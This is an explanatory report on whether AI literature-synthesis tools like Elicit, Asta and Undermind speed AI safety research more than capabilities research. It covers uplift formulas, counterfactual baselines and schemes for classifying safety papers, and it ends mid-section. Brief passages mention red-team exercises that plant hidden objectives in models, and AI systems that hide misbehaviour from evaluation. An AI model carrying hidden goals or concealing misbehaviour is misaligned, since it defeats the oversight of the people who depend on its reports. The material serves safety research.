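# Measuring whether AI research-synthesis tools speed safety research more than capabilities research

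## The question, the tools and the two kinds of research

A research-synthesis tool is an AI system that finds, reads and summarises research literature. A researcher types a question in ordinary language, and the tool returns a list of relevant papers, a table of their findings or a written report with citations. Scientists in many fields use these tools, including AI researchers, some of whom work to make AI systems safer and others to make them more capable. Both groups can use the same tool for any question, so a tool that speeds up AI research will probably speed up both kinds, though perhaps not equally, and the question is which kind gains more.

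Nobody has directly measured whether AI research-synthesis tools speed safety research more than capabilities research. People have debated the question since at least 2022, mostly in discussions of a single tool. Researchers later proposed ways to track the difference.

### How the tools work

An ordinary chatbot does this job badly. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, generates references the same way it generates other text, from patterns in its training data, so some of the papers it cites do not exist. For this reason, Dementia Researcher's *Using AI for a Literature Review, Without Fake References* (2026), a guide for working scientists, leaves general chatbots off its list of tools to trust.

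Research-synthesis tools retrieve passages from a database of real papers and feed them to a language model, which composes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, built a model of this kind with the University of Washington because general-purpose systems often cited irrelevant work or made up sources.

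The nonprofit Ought first built the tool Elicit. Its 2022 plan for the tool, also titled *Elicit*, illustrates the steps with the question of how caffeine affects longevity.

The tool begins by turning the question into searches. Asta, Ai2's current tool, reformulates a query into several search strategies, according to Ai2's *Getting Started Guide*. Undermind, a commercial rival, first asks the user follow-up questions.

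Those searches run over an index of papers. The language model matches meanings as well as words, so a paper can come up even if it shares no keyword with the question. In the caffeine example, Elicit would collect the 1,000 papers most likely to be relevant. Many tools also follow citations in both directions. According to the OECD, Elicit goes through all the references of the papers the user has selected and all the later papers that cite them. Researchers also do this by hand in Google Scholar, but it takes longer.

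The next step is to rank and filter the papers. For caffeine, the plan is for Elicit to keep only randomised trials (experiments in which chance decides who gets the treatment) that were published after 2015 and had at least 100 participants, all human. For each remaining paper, the model writes a one-sentence answer to the user's question and extracts details such as who took part and what outcome the study measured. The last step is to combine the findings and cite a source for each, so that the reader can check them.

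Checking matters because retrieval helps prevent tools from inventing papers but does much less to prevent them from misreporting real ones. When Ought first used GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to summarise abstracts, the summaries sometimes contained claims that the abstract did not support, even though the model had the whole abstract. Further training made the summaries clearer but at first made the fabrication worse. Better training data then reduced the fabrication but did not eliminate it.

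In late 2026 the specialist tools include Elicit, Asta and Undermind. Elicit searches 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, and now has a research agent that also draws on a user's own documents. Ai2 says Asta's index holds more than 225 million papers, over 12 million of them in full text. In October 2026 Ai2 made AstaBrief, the model that writes Asta's quick reports, available for anyone to download. Undermind evaluates hundreds of papers per search and also runs inside Claude and ChatGPT. The big general-purpose assistants have "deep research" modes that search the web at length and write cited reports, so specialist tools and chatbots are no longer clearly distinct.

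Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026) covers a paper by academics at Oxford and Imperial College London, who think AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster, with people still overseeing the result. But reading is only part of research. To take two invented shares, a researcher who spends a tenth of the working week on literature would save 9.5% of the week by getting through it 20 times faster, and one who spends a fifth would save 19%. A tool that worked equally well on safety and capabilities papers could therefore help one group more, because that group spends more of its time reading.

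### Safety research and capabilities research

Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the harm they do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) mentions one line of this research, in which a "red team" plants a hidden objective in a language model and a "blue team" tries to detect it. The exercise is practice for the harder case of a model with an objective that nobody planted or knows about.

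Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems more able, or cheaper to build and run. One example is the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Gundlach and colleagues between transformers and an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a small computing budget (10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations) and 26 times as efficient with thirty times that budget. A team working on a new network design hopes for a similar gain.

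The blue team might ask a research-synthesis tool for every published method of detecting concealed behaviour in a model, and the design team might ask for every published way of cutting the cost of a training run. Many projects are harder to classify as safety or capabilities research than these two, and people in the field disagree about them.

### Why the order of progress matters

Even if both kinds of research will eventually get done, which one a tool speeds up more can matter because of timing. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that people worried about catastrophic risks from AI should deliberately speed up chosen applications of it, including automated safety research. They do not expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades, since the market will supply most valuable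 ones soon after they become possible. In some cases, the possible gain may be only weeks or months. But when AI is advancing quickly, systems built a few months apart can differ greatly in power, so a small speedup could make a protective technology arrive before the danger it protects against instead of after it. If automated research on keeping AI under control arrives before automated research on making it more powerful, safety techniques might keep up. The general name for this strategy is differential technological development.

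The same point applies to the safety tax, which is the extra work a developer has to do to keep a system of a given power safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that every four hours of capabilities work require one hour of safety work, a tax of 25 per cent. A new tool then multiplies everyone's hourly output by 1.5 in capabilities research and by 1.2 in safety research. Four hours of capabilities work now produce what six used to, which requires an hour and a half of safety work at the old pace, or an hour and a quarter with the tool. The tax has risen to about 31 per cent, even though the tool sped up both kinds of research. If the two multipliers were swapped, the tax would fall to 20 per cent. A developer who kept safety hours at 25 per cent of capabilities hours would do too little safety work in the first case and more than required in the second.

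Speeding up a useful AI application may also speed up AI in general and leave less time to prepare. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this risk for some applications in their *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They think tools for automated negotiation are probably too far from core AI development to make much difference, but that automating research in one area may help to automate it in others. In those cases, they would weigh the benefit of having the application early against what the world would have gained from the extra time. A general literature tool seems to be one of those cases, since users can also apply it to papers on faster training. The argument for differential development is therefore not enough to recommend building one, because the case for it depends on who gains and how much.

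### The dispute over Elicit

Ought, an alignment nonprofit, faced this question early. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and Ought built Elicit partly as an alignment project. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ought contrasted training a whole AI system on its final results with assembling one from small steps that people understand and supervise. Elicit was a bet on the second approach. Ought thought such systems would be harder to corrupt, because they are not trained to maximize a final score, and more useful where results take too long to observe, as in long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research. It hoped AI would then do more for good reasoning than for persuasion or military robotics.

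A commenter asked whether Ought worried that Elicit would speed up capabilities research, and speed it up more than safety research. Ought conceded that Elicit would contribute something to capabilities research. But it argued that anyone who expects that contribution to be large must think Elicit is extremely useful, and should therefore expect it to be extremely useful for safety research too.

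This shows at most that the two effects rise together, not that they are equal or that the effect on safety is larger. The hypothetical tool above, with its multipliers of 1.5 and 1.2, is very useful to both groups and still raises the safety tax. To conclude that a tool is equally useful to both, we would also need to know, for instance, that the two groups ask similar kinds of questions and that the tool's index covers their literatures equally well.

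There was some reason to doubt both for the Elicit of 2022. Ought said the tool worked best on empirical questions of the form "What are the effects of X on Y?", but the safety work Ought most wanted to support was conceptual. In a public question session in August 2022, Ought said that Elicit searched the Semantic Scholar collection of academic papers, whereas a good deal of alignment writing appears on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum instead. Tools that search the open web may have closed that gap since. On the other hand, a young field with scattered writings and few textbooks might gain more from a good search tool than an established field would. These are guesses about the size of an effect, and settling them requires data.

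Ought also thought it would be surprising if Elicit helped capabilities much compared with tools and organisations that pursue capabilities on purpose. That is probably true, but the commenter had asked how Elicit's effect on capabilities compares with its effect on safety. On a more generous reading, Ought meant that capabilities researchers already had better tools, so Elicit would add little for them. That claim needs separate evidence about what each group would have used without Elicit.

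The rest of Ought's reply was that it could choose whom to serve. It said it favoured more altruistic actors when deciding whom to work with, give access to and improve Elicit for. It also said it would shift its attention towards safety researchers, which it admitted it was not yet doing very well. Ought also monitored use, and in the August session it said it could restrict usage if necessary.

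A choice of this kind lasts only as long as the organisation that makes it. In September 2023 Ought spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose, and sold it the intellectual property (Ought, 2023). The board that approved the sale, which included Cotton-Barratt, wanted Elicit to be able to raise money and grow. A year earlier Ought had pointed out that a nonprofit has no obligation to make a commercially successful product. The new company had investors, and its announcement of $9 million in funding listed OpenAI, Genentech and Novartis among the places where people used the tool. OpenAI also employs safety researchers, so we cannot tell from the listing which kind of work Elicit was helping there, but the listing does make it hard to believe that access depended on altruism.

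None of this proves that Elicit did harm. Ought expected Elicit to reduce risk overall, partly by showing that AI built from supervised steps can compete, and that benefit could exist even if capabilities researchers gained more from the tool than safety researchers did. Ought also promised to study Elicit's effects and to change course if the harms outweighed the benefits. It listed a randomised trial of Elicit on research tasks as one possible way to study them. A trial that included both kinds of researcher would have given far better evidence on the commenter's question than the forum exchange did.

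### Measures that could track the difference

Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear whether productivity improvements differ between safety teams and other teams. They said the improvements might differ because safety progress is harder to measure than capabilities progress, especially if AI systems hide misbehaviour, and work that is hard to measure may be hard to accelerate.

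They write about the automation of AI research in general, including literature tools, coding agents and much else. They propose fourteen metrics and recommend that AI companies use three of them to compare safety research with capabilities research.

One approach is to test AI systems on research tasks, such as replicating a machine-learning paper or picking which idea to try, and to compare the improvement on safety tasks with the improvement on capabilities tasks. Chan and colleagues rate this as highly feasible because companies already publish such scores. But the approach has considerable weaknesses. Test tasks are tidier than real research, some of the answers may have leaked into training data, scores depend on the set-up, and models soon reach the top of the scale. Existing tests also mostly cover software engineering, so the safety half of the comparison is largely missing. Chan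 and colleagues call for new tests on work closer to safety, such as interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model). And because the AI works alone in these tests, the scores don't measure how much a human researcher gains from using it.

Trials with people come closer to that. The experimenter gives the same research tasks to people working with AI, people working without it and AI alone, then reports each group's performance and the gaps between them. Chan and colleagues rate this as moderately feasible. Skilled participants are expensive, and someone has to find matching tasks and set rules for how people and AI work together. The results also depend on how expert the participants are, which makes trials from different years hard to compare, and on which tasks the experimenter picks, since open-ended problems favour collaboration and well-defined ones favour AI alone. If the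 safety tasks in a trial are less well defined than the capabilities tasks, the effect of that difference may be mistaken for a difference between safety and capabilities research.

The cheapest measure is a regular survey of a company's research staff. The company asks them how much faster AI makes them at each kind of task, or how many hours a week it saves them, and then compares the answers by team, such as safety and pre-training (the team that runs the first and largest stage of a model's training). Chan and colleagues rate this as highly feasible, and note that Anthropic has already published results from an internal survey on whether one of its models could replace a junior researcher. The main practical difficulty is getting staff to keep responding.

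The answers may not be accurate. People may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it, and they may leave out a task when AI has taken over so much of it that they no longer think of it as part of their job. Dividing one team's figure by the other's cancels the error if both teams misjudge by the same proportion, but they probably don't if one team adopted the tools a year before the other. Still, the task categories that Chan and colleagues suggest for the survey include literature review, so a company could use each team's answers for that category alone to get a rough first estimate for research-synthesis tools, at little more than the cost of a questionnaire.

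## Defining the effect to be estimated

Before surveying researchers, a company has to decide which effect it wants to estimate. A researcher's uplift from a tool is their output with the tool divided by what their output would have been without it, so an uplift of 1.1 means 10 per cent more research from the same working year. Differential uplift is the uplift of safety researchers divided by the uplift of capabilities researchers. A value above 1 means the tool increases safety researchers' output by a larger proportion. We can't observe either ratio directly, because no researcher can work the same year both with and without the tool, but we can estimate both from how much time researchers spend on literature, how much faster the tool makes that work, and how many of them use it.

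### The uplift of one researcher

Let s be the share of working time that a researcher spends on literature before the tool arrives, and g the factor by which the tool speeds that work up. Take a project of 100 hours, 25 of them on literature, and a tool that doubles the speed (s = 25%, g = 2). The literature now takes 12.5 hours, the rest still takes 75, and the researcher finishes in 87.5 hours. Dividing 100 by 87.5 gives an uplift of 1.14. In general:

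U = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. It holds if every project needs as much literature work as before, in fixed proportion to everything else, and if the tool doesn't affect the other work. Even a tool that made literature work instant would leave 75 hours of other work, so the uplift cannot exceed 1/(1 − s), which is 1.33 here.

Real researchers would probably read more once reading became cheap, and their research might be better for it. Economists usually allow for this kind of adjustment with a Cobb-Douglas production function. Output is then proportional to L<sup>s</sup> × R<sup>1−s</sup>, where L is the amount of literature work done and R the amount of everything else. A researcher who wants the most output keeps spending a quarter of the week on literature and gets through g times as much of it. R stays the same, and the uplift is:

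U = g<sup>s</sup>

For the same researcher that comes to 1.19. In a 2026 analysis of coding agents at Anthropic, Kwa, of the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, uses this form and also a more general one that contains both formulas:

U = [s × g<sup>σ−1</sup> + (1 − s)]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one kind of work can replace the other. At σ = 0, neither can replace the other at all, and the expression reduces to fixed proportions. As σ approaches 1, the expression becomes Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 2, our researcher's uplift would be 1.25.

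For a tool that doubles the speed of literature work, the choice of formula changes the estimate only slightly. For the nearly 20-fold speedup that the Oxford and Imperial academics had in mind, output rises by a factor of 1.31 under fixed proportions and 2.11 under Cobb-Douglas. Faster reading alone seems unlikely to double the output of someone who spends three-quarters of the week on other things, so the lower figure is safer for very fast tools.

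The choice between fixed proportions and Cobb-Douglas can even determine which group gains more. In an invented example, the tool works poorly on safety literature and speeds up that work only 1.5 times, but it speeds up work on capabilities literature 5 times. Safety researchers spend 25% of their time on literature and capabilities researchers spend 10%. With fixed proportions, safety research has a slightly larger overall speedup, 1.091 times compared with 1.087. With Cobb-Douglas, capabilities research has a clearly larger one, 1.17 times compared with 1.11, because in that formula the overall gain keeps growing as a small part of the job gets much faster.

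We can find out which formula is more accurate by looking at how researchers spend their time after they adopt the tool. The share of time our first researcher spends on literature falls from 25% to about 14% under fixed proportions but stays at 25% under Cobb-Douglas. Kwa suggests the same check for coding. Chan and colleagues propose automated tracking of how researchers divide their time as a metric, which would supply the data.

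The fixed-proportions formula requires the value of s from before people start using the tool. A survey of people who already use it might find the 14%, and putting that into the formula would give an uplift of 1.08 instead of 1.14.

### From one researcher to two groups

A tool has no effect on people who don't use it, so a group's average uplift is 1 + a(U − 1), where a is the adoption rate, the share of the group that uses the tool regularly in its research. The table works through the whole calculation for two groups, using fixed proportions and entirely invented inputs.

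| | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time on literature (s) | 25% | 10% |
| Speedup on literature work (g) | 2 | 2 |
| Uplift of a user (U) | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Adoption rate (a) | 40% | 80% |
| Average uplift of the group | 1.057 | 1.042 |
| Number of researchers | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Gain, in extra researchers | 57 | 842 |

Among users of the tool, safety researchers have an advantage of almost 9 per cent. When non-users are included, the advantage falls to 1.4 per cent because capabilities researchers are twice as likely to use the tool. If safety adoption fell below about 29 per cent, capabilities researchers as a group would gain proportionally more, even though each safety user would still gain more than each capabilities user.

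The averaging step assumes that users are typical of their group, which may not be true. The people who read most have the most reason to adopt a literature tool, and if they adopt it more often than others, the group's average *s* understates what users gain. Adoption also changes quickly. Elsevier, the scientific publisher, surveyed more than 3,200 researchers and found that 58% used AI in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, according to Research Live's *Lack of time for work a concern for researchers, says report*. That figure covers all fields and any use of AI, so it can't be used as the value of *a* here, but a change that large would be enough to reverse the result in the table.

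### Proportional and absolute gains

Safety research gains slightly more proportionally, but capabilities research gains almost fifteen times as much when the gain is measured in extra researchers. Both calculations are right, so anyone judging whether the tool is a good idea has to choose between them or combine them.

An "extra researcher" here is a unit equal to the amount of work one person did before the tool. Kwa separates serial uplift, where the same people work faster, from parallel uplift, where there are more people. Hiring 57 new safety researchers would probably help less than making 1,000 existing ones 5.7 per cent faster, since new people need managing and sometimes duplicate each other's work.

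The proportional answer is the right one for questions about balance. One example is the safety tax, where the tool shifts the ratio of safety work to capabilities work from 1 in 20 to 1 in 19.7. Another is a race between the two fields. Suppose that, at the present pace, a dangerous system and the technique for controlling it are both ten years away, and that each field's progress is proportional to its researchers' output (a large simplification, since progress also depends on computing power). With the tool, the technique arrives after 9.46 years and the system after 9.60, about seven weeks later.

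But in the same race, the dangerous system arrives nearly five months sooner with the tool. For anyone whose preparations don't speed up along with the research, the absolute gain to capabilities matters more than the seven weeks. Chan and colleagues give the example of institutions, which already take years to work out what a new technology does and how to respond, and could be left less prepared by faster progress. Absolute figures are also the ones to use when comparing the tool with other ways to spend the money. A funder who could pay for either the tool or 100 more safety researchers needs to know that the tool adds as much to safety research as about 57 of them would, and how much it also adds to capabilities research.

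The two answers differ only in how much weight they give a safety researcher. Counting researchers weights everyone equally, while taking the ratio weights each safety researcher 20 times as heavily as each capabilities researcher, because the safety field in the example is a twentieth of the size. The tool is worth building if the weight is above 842 divided by 57, or just under 15. Someone who thinks one more safety researcher offsets the risk added by 20 more capabilities researchers should therefore want the tool built, and someone who puts the number at 10 should not.

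### Compared with what?

The effect depends heavily on what "without the tool" means. A researcher who lost access to Elicit or Asta might use a general chatbot or Google Scholar instead, or might avoid AI altogether. The counterfactual baseline is what researchers would have used and produced without the tool.

Suppose that a piece of literature work takes 10 hours with ordinary academic search, 6 with a general chatbot and 5 with the specialist tool. The tool is then twice as fast as search but only 1.2 times as fast as the chatbot. The 100-hour safety project, with its 25 hours of literature, would take 90 hours with the chatbot and 87.5 with the tool. A capabilities project with 10 hours of literature would take 96 and 95. Most of what looked like the tool's effect is something a chatbot could have done anyway. If the groups have different baselines, the comparison between them changes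 too:

| Safety researchers would have used | Capabilities researchers would have used | Differential uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | Ordinary search | 1.09 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 1.02 |
| Ordinary search | Chatbot | 1.13 |
| Chatbot | Ordinary search | 0.98 |

These hours are invented, but there are reasons to expect real baselines to differ. People at a company that builds chatbots can presumably use its newest one, while an independent safety researcher may have to pay for something weaker. Ordinary search may also help safety researchers less than capabilities researchers. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* describes a 2022 questionnaire for alignment researchers. About half of the 22 respondents seemed to communicate their research mainly on the Alignment Forum, where an academic search engine is less help. Ought's defence of Elicit, on its more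 generous reading, rested on such a difference in baselines.

For a developer or funder deciding on one tool, the right baseline is whatever each group would have used without it. In late 2026 that will often be a chatbot with a deep research mode. A no-AI baseline measures how AI as a whole has changed the balance between the fields.

It is difficult to find out what people would have used instead. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of fabricated and invalid citations, includes a survey question on how researchers look for related work. The options are keyword search, following citations from other papers, browsing conference proceedings, and AI-powered tools. The last option covers both ChatGPT and Connected Papers, a specialist tool, so we can't use the answers to separate two of the baselines we need. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) asked 13 climate scientists, after they had used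 an AI assistant, to estimate how many hours a similar contribution would normally take them without one. This is easy to do, but it relies on memory and guesswork.

Watching people work without AI would be better evidence, but it is getting difficult. In METR's (2026) experiments, a growing share of software developers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour on tasks they had picked themselves, and 30% to 50% said they were keeping some tasks out of the experiments for the same reason. If the same happens with literature work, a no-AI baseline may soon exist only in old data and people's recollections.

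A no-AI baseline also includes everything else AI does for a researcher, and the total effect can have the opposite sign from that of a literature tool. Suppose capabilities researchers spend half their time on code and safety researchers a fifth, and AI doubles the speed of both coding and literature work. With the earlier literature shares, capabilities researchers get an uplift of 1.43 and safety researchers 1.29, so AI in general favours capabilities by about 10 per cent, while the literature tool on its own favours safety. A survey that asks only how much faster "AI" makes people would measure the effect of AI in general, but its results could easily be mistaken for evidence about the literature tool.

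An estimate also has to state which other tools people have, because the effects of separate tools don't simply add up. Once a coding agent has cut the time spent on code, literature work takes up a larger share of the time that remains, so a literature tool has a larger effect. In this example, the literature tool speeds up a capabilities researcher by a factor of 1.07 if they already have the coding agent and 1.05 if they don't.

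### Speed, value and quality

The formulas above treat output as one thing, but researchers change what they do when a task takes less time. METR (2026) therefore separates three measures of uplift. In its example, a software engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests (packages of changes to a program). AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33 on old tasks. But the engineer still divides the day equally, and so writes four documents and eight pull requests. Without AI, this new day's work would have taken twelve hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5 on new tasks.

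The uplift in value is how much more the day's work is worth, and it lies between the two. If the work's worth is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, the uplift in value is 1.41. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that this order holds for a person who divides their time to get the most value and for whom doing twice as much of every task would double the value. It may not hold for people who misjudge how much AI helps them or who use it because they enjoy it.

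Fixed proportions give the uplift on old tasks, and Cobb-Douglas gives one estimate of the uplift in value. A third measure comes from asking researchers how long this week's work would have taken without the tool. For the safety researcher, with s = 25% and g = 2, the three figures are 1.14, 1.19 and 1.25. For the capabilities researcher, with s = 10% and the same g, they are 1.05, 1.07 and 1.10. The differential uplift is 1.09 on the old-task measure and 1.14 on the third, so asking about this week's work exaggerates the difference between the groups as well as each group's gain.

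The exaggeration can be far worse for what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", which people never did before AI because they took too long, but now do often because AI makes them quick. One of the two uses AI to write personal apps that would each once have taken months. He hadn't been writing any before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him. Similarly, a researcher can use a literature tool to produce a cited report on a side issue that would have taken a week to write by hand, skim it once and forget it, yet appear to have saved a week. This is why METR's 2026 survey of technical workers asked about value as well as speed.

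Tasks that AI makes quick can distort g too. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimate that the chatbot Claude raises productivity by roughly 17 per cent. They multiplied the share of work for which people regularly use Claude, about 11 per cent, by the natural logarithm of a fivefold speedup, which is the Cobb-Douglas rule in another form. METR thinks this estimate is probably too high, because the fivefold figure comes from requests that people chose to give Claude, and other work of the same type may gain much less. Similarly, if a literature tool answers its users' questions five times as fast as they could, it does not follow that g = 5 for all their reading.

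The gain must also account for the time researchers spend checking the quality of the tool's output. If the tool halves a ten-hour job but the researcher spends two and a half hours verifying the citations, g falls from 2 to 1.33, and with five hours of verifying there is no gain. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research group Epoch AI, and all four who brought up reliability said that checking reduces the gain from AI output in general. Safety researchers could lose more time to checking than capabilities researchers if their questions have less clear-cut answers.

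Errors that nobody catches do more harm. Under fixed proportions, a drop in the value of the output cancels the time saved once it reaches s(1 − 1/g), which is 12.5 per cent for the safety researcher in the example and 5 per cent for the capabilities researcher. The safety researcher would lose 12.5 per cent if, in one project out of eight, the tool missed an earlier paper and the project turned out worthless as a result. A good tool could also find a paper that an ordinary search would have missed, and then the uplift in value would be larger than any measure of time saved.

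### How long researchers spend on literature

Most of the inputs so far are invented, and s should be the easiest to replace with data. The best figures cover science as a whole and don't single out AI researchers. In a 2019 Elsevier survey of 1,450 researchers, respondents spent an average of four hours and eight minutes a week searching for articles, according to Matthews in *Do researchers trust each other's work?*. Elsevier's Mulligan, in *Avoiding extra sifts and longer shifts*, puts the time spent reading them at more than five hours. Together that is a little under a quarter of a 40-hour week. The survey predates today's tools, so it is a reasonable measure of s before they arrived.

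The split between searching and reading matters as much as the total time. Participants in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), who thought aloud as they worked, found relevant papers faster with AI but kept careful reading and critical evaluation for themselves. If a tool halves four hours of searching but doesn't shorten five hours of reading, the total falls from nine hours to seven, and g is only 1.29. The uplifts in the two-group example would then be about 1.06 for a safety researcher and 1.02 for a capabilities researcher.

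Machine-learning researchers' work has been described but hardly ever quantified. Seven of Owen's eight participants mentioned studying other people's work, typically in a literature review early in a project, and all eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. That fits a low s but gives no percentage. At least one of the eight also worked on interpretability, which many would count as safety research.

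A few respondents to the 2022 alignment survey gave percentages. One put reading at perhaps 10% of working time. Another, who spent half the time programming experiments, put reading papers and posts at 20%, and a third spent 70–75% of interpretability time on coding and debugging. Time use may therefore vary as much within safety research as between safety and capabilities research. With the adoption rates in the example and s at 10% for capabilities, safety gains more only if its researchers spend more than 19% of their time on literature, a threshold that falls between the two reading figures.

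A third respondent doubted that s was the right quantity to look at. This person wrote that tools for understanding large bodies of scientific literature would not accelerate alignment as much, and might accelerate neutral or harmful research, because alignment was held up more by the difficulty of understanding half-formed ideas from a few people. That is a prediction that g is lower for safety, which cannot be tested by measuring reading time.

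Better data on s would not be expensive to collect. Owen suggests measuring time use through screen recording. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty research tasks that could serve as categories, though it does not give hours for them. In its 2026 survey, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics or PhD students, how they divide their working time, but it published its results without analysing those answers.

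## Sorting researchers, questions and papers into safety and capabilities

The adoption rate, the share of time spent on literature and the speedup all need separate values for safety and capabilities researchers, so an evaluator has to decide who belongs in each group. The evaluator can sort people, projects, papers or single queries to a tool, and the choice can change the results.

### What to sort

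Sorting by researcher is the natural choice, since each uplift is measured for one researcher and a company can sort by team. But some researchers do both kinds of work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) suggests how common this could be. It examined the neighbouring divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 9.5% of the papers it studied contained keywords from both fields, but 51% of authors with two or more papers had a mixed record. If safety and capabilities research mix in a similar way, a single label will be wrong for many researchers.

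Classifying researchers by team also misses how they use the time they save. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers freed from routine tasks by AI could spend more time overseeing AI systems or advancing capabilities. It is better to ask people how they divide their time, and to count someone as, say, 0.6 of a safety researcher and 0.4 of a capabilities researcher. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) splits papers between institutions in much the same way, so a company that employs two of a paper's four authors gets credit for half the paper.

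A project is easier to label than a person because it usually has one main aim. But outsiders seldom have a list of projects, and researchers do some of their reading before they have chosen a project.

Most published schemes sort papers because papers are public and easy to count, but a lot of work never becomes a paper. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model sort the titles of publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Commenters objected that these companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, which makes safety look like a larger share of their work than it is. The data also left out posts that Anthropic publishes only on its alignment blog, which makes safety's share look smaller.

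Queries are the closest record of what people use a tool for, but the purpose of a query is seldom clear from its text. Someone who asks how to tell whether a model's stated reasoning matches its real reasoning may be looking for deception, or may want a model that is better at mathematics. A few heavy users may also account for many of the queries.

The best unit for measuring differential uplift is probably the individual researcher. Each researcher would use a list of their current projects to estimate the share of their time spent on each kind of work. Their papers and queries can then serve as a check on those estimates.

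### Borderline research

Some research areas are hard to classify as safety or capabilities, whether we sort researchers, questions or papers. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, covers interpretability, learning from human feedback, safety evaluations and robustness to unfamiliar data, but capabilities researchers also have reasons to work on all four. We can sort such work by intent (what the researchers hoped to achieve), by use (what people did with the results) or by venue (where it appeared).

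The same interpretability method can serve safety or capabilities research. A team that uses it to look for a hidden objective in a model is doing safety research by intent, but the work is capabilities research by use if another team applies the method to find and remove parts of the network that do little, making the model cheaper to run. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences and counted interpretability as safety whenever it gave general insight into how models reason, even if the model was a toy. Under that rule, interpretability is the largest safety category, with 761 of 2,182 papers. Sorting by venue wouldn't separate the two fields, because 97% of the safety papers appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences, alongside capabilities research.

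In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) treats Christiano and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) and Ouyang and colleagues' *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) as canonical alignment papers. OpenAI then used the technique to train ChatGPT, which made language models far more useful and easier to sell. The work is therefore among the most successful capabilities research of its decade if classified by use. It is ordinary machine learning if classified by venue, since both papers appeared at NeurIPS, one of the field's main general conferences.

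Evaluations can also serve both safety and capabilities research. A test of whether a model can do AI research on its own gives warning of a risk, but it also measures an ability that developers want. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong results on such tests to publish them voluntarily, for marketing and recruiting. Once a developer trains models to score higher on the test, it helps capabilities research, whatever its designers intended.

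Robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs are unfamiliar or someone has tampered with them. This prevents accidents and also makes a better product. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) treats robustness as one of its three areas. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) also includes it, along with explainability and unwanted bias, in its definition in *How we define AI safety tools*. Silva counts robustness as safety for language models and agents but not for narrow image classifiers.

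Sorting work by how its results are used comes closest to measuring whether a tool makes AI safer faster than it makes AI more powerful. But it can take years to find out how people use a result. Sorting by intent is more practical, because anyone who can ask the researchers or read their project plan can learn their intent right away. Intent is harder to infer from publications, since 37% of Silva's safety papers describe no harm of any kind in the abstract.

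### How published schemes find safety papers

The simplest method is a keyword search. Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 safety terms, some specific ("reward hacking", "shutdown problem") and some very common ("testing", "validation"). They tried the list on 225 papers, a third about safety, a third about ethics and a third about neither. It caught 90.67% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41.3%. The false-positive rate must be lower for conference papers in general, because the safety and ethics lists together matched less than 12% of the 102,329 papers they collected. Even so, a language model then judged each match by its main topic and rejected nearly half. In a similar search for alignment papers, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) retrieved 790 papers, and annotators found that 497 were about alignment.

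Citations can also help identify safety papers. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader started from about 350 known safety papers, collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude pick out about 3,000 as safety papers. This method finds papers with unusual vocabulary, but it favours topics close to those in the starting list and misses most blog posts.

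ETO built a classifier to identify safety articles. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as relevant to safety or not. They then wrote 83 rough labelling rules, most of them keyword matches, and trained the classifier on the labels that the rules produced. In a test on articles with human labels, 73.1% of those the classifier flagged were safety articles (its precision), and it caught 79.8% of all the safety articles (its recall). The human labels were also unreliable, since other researchers who independently relabelled 256 of the articles agreed with the first label only 75% of the time.

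Precision depends on how common safety articles are in the test set. ETO's scores imply that about 30% of its test articles were safety articles, while the classifier finds only about 2% in AI research as a whole. Precision across the whole collection could therefore be quite different from 73%, and only hand-checking a random sample from that collection would settle it.

The newest schemes replace the training with written definitions given to a language model. Silva did this in two stages. A quick screen kept 3,172 possible safety papers, and a closer reading confirmed 2,182 of them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a model from the same family on 55,794 papers from the three largest machine-learning conferences and counted 2,328 as safety.

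The estimates of safety's share vary widely:

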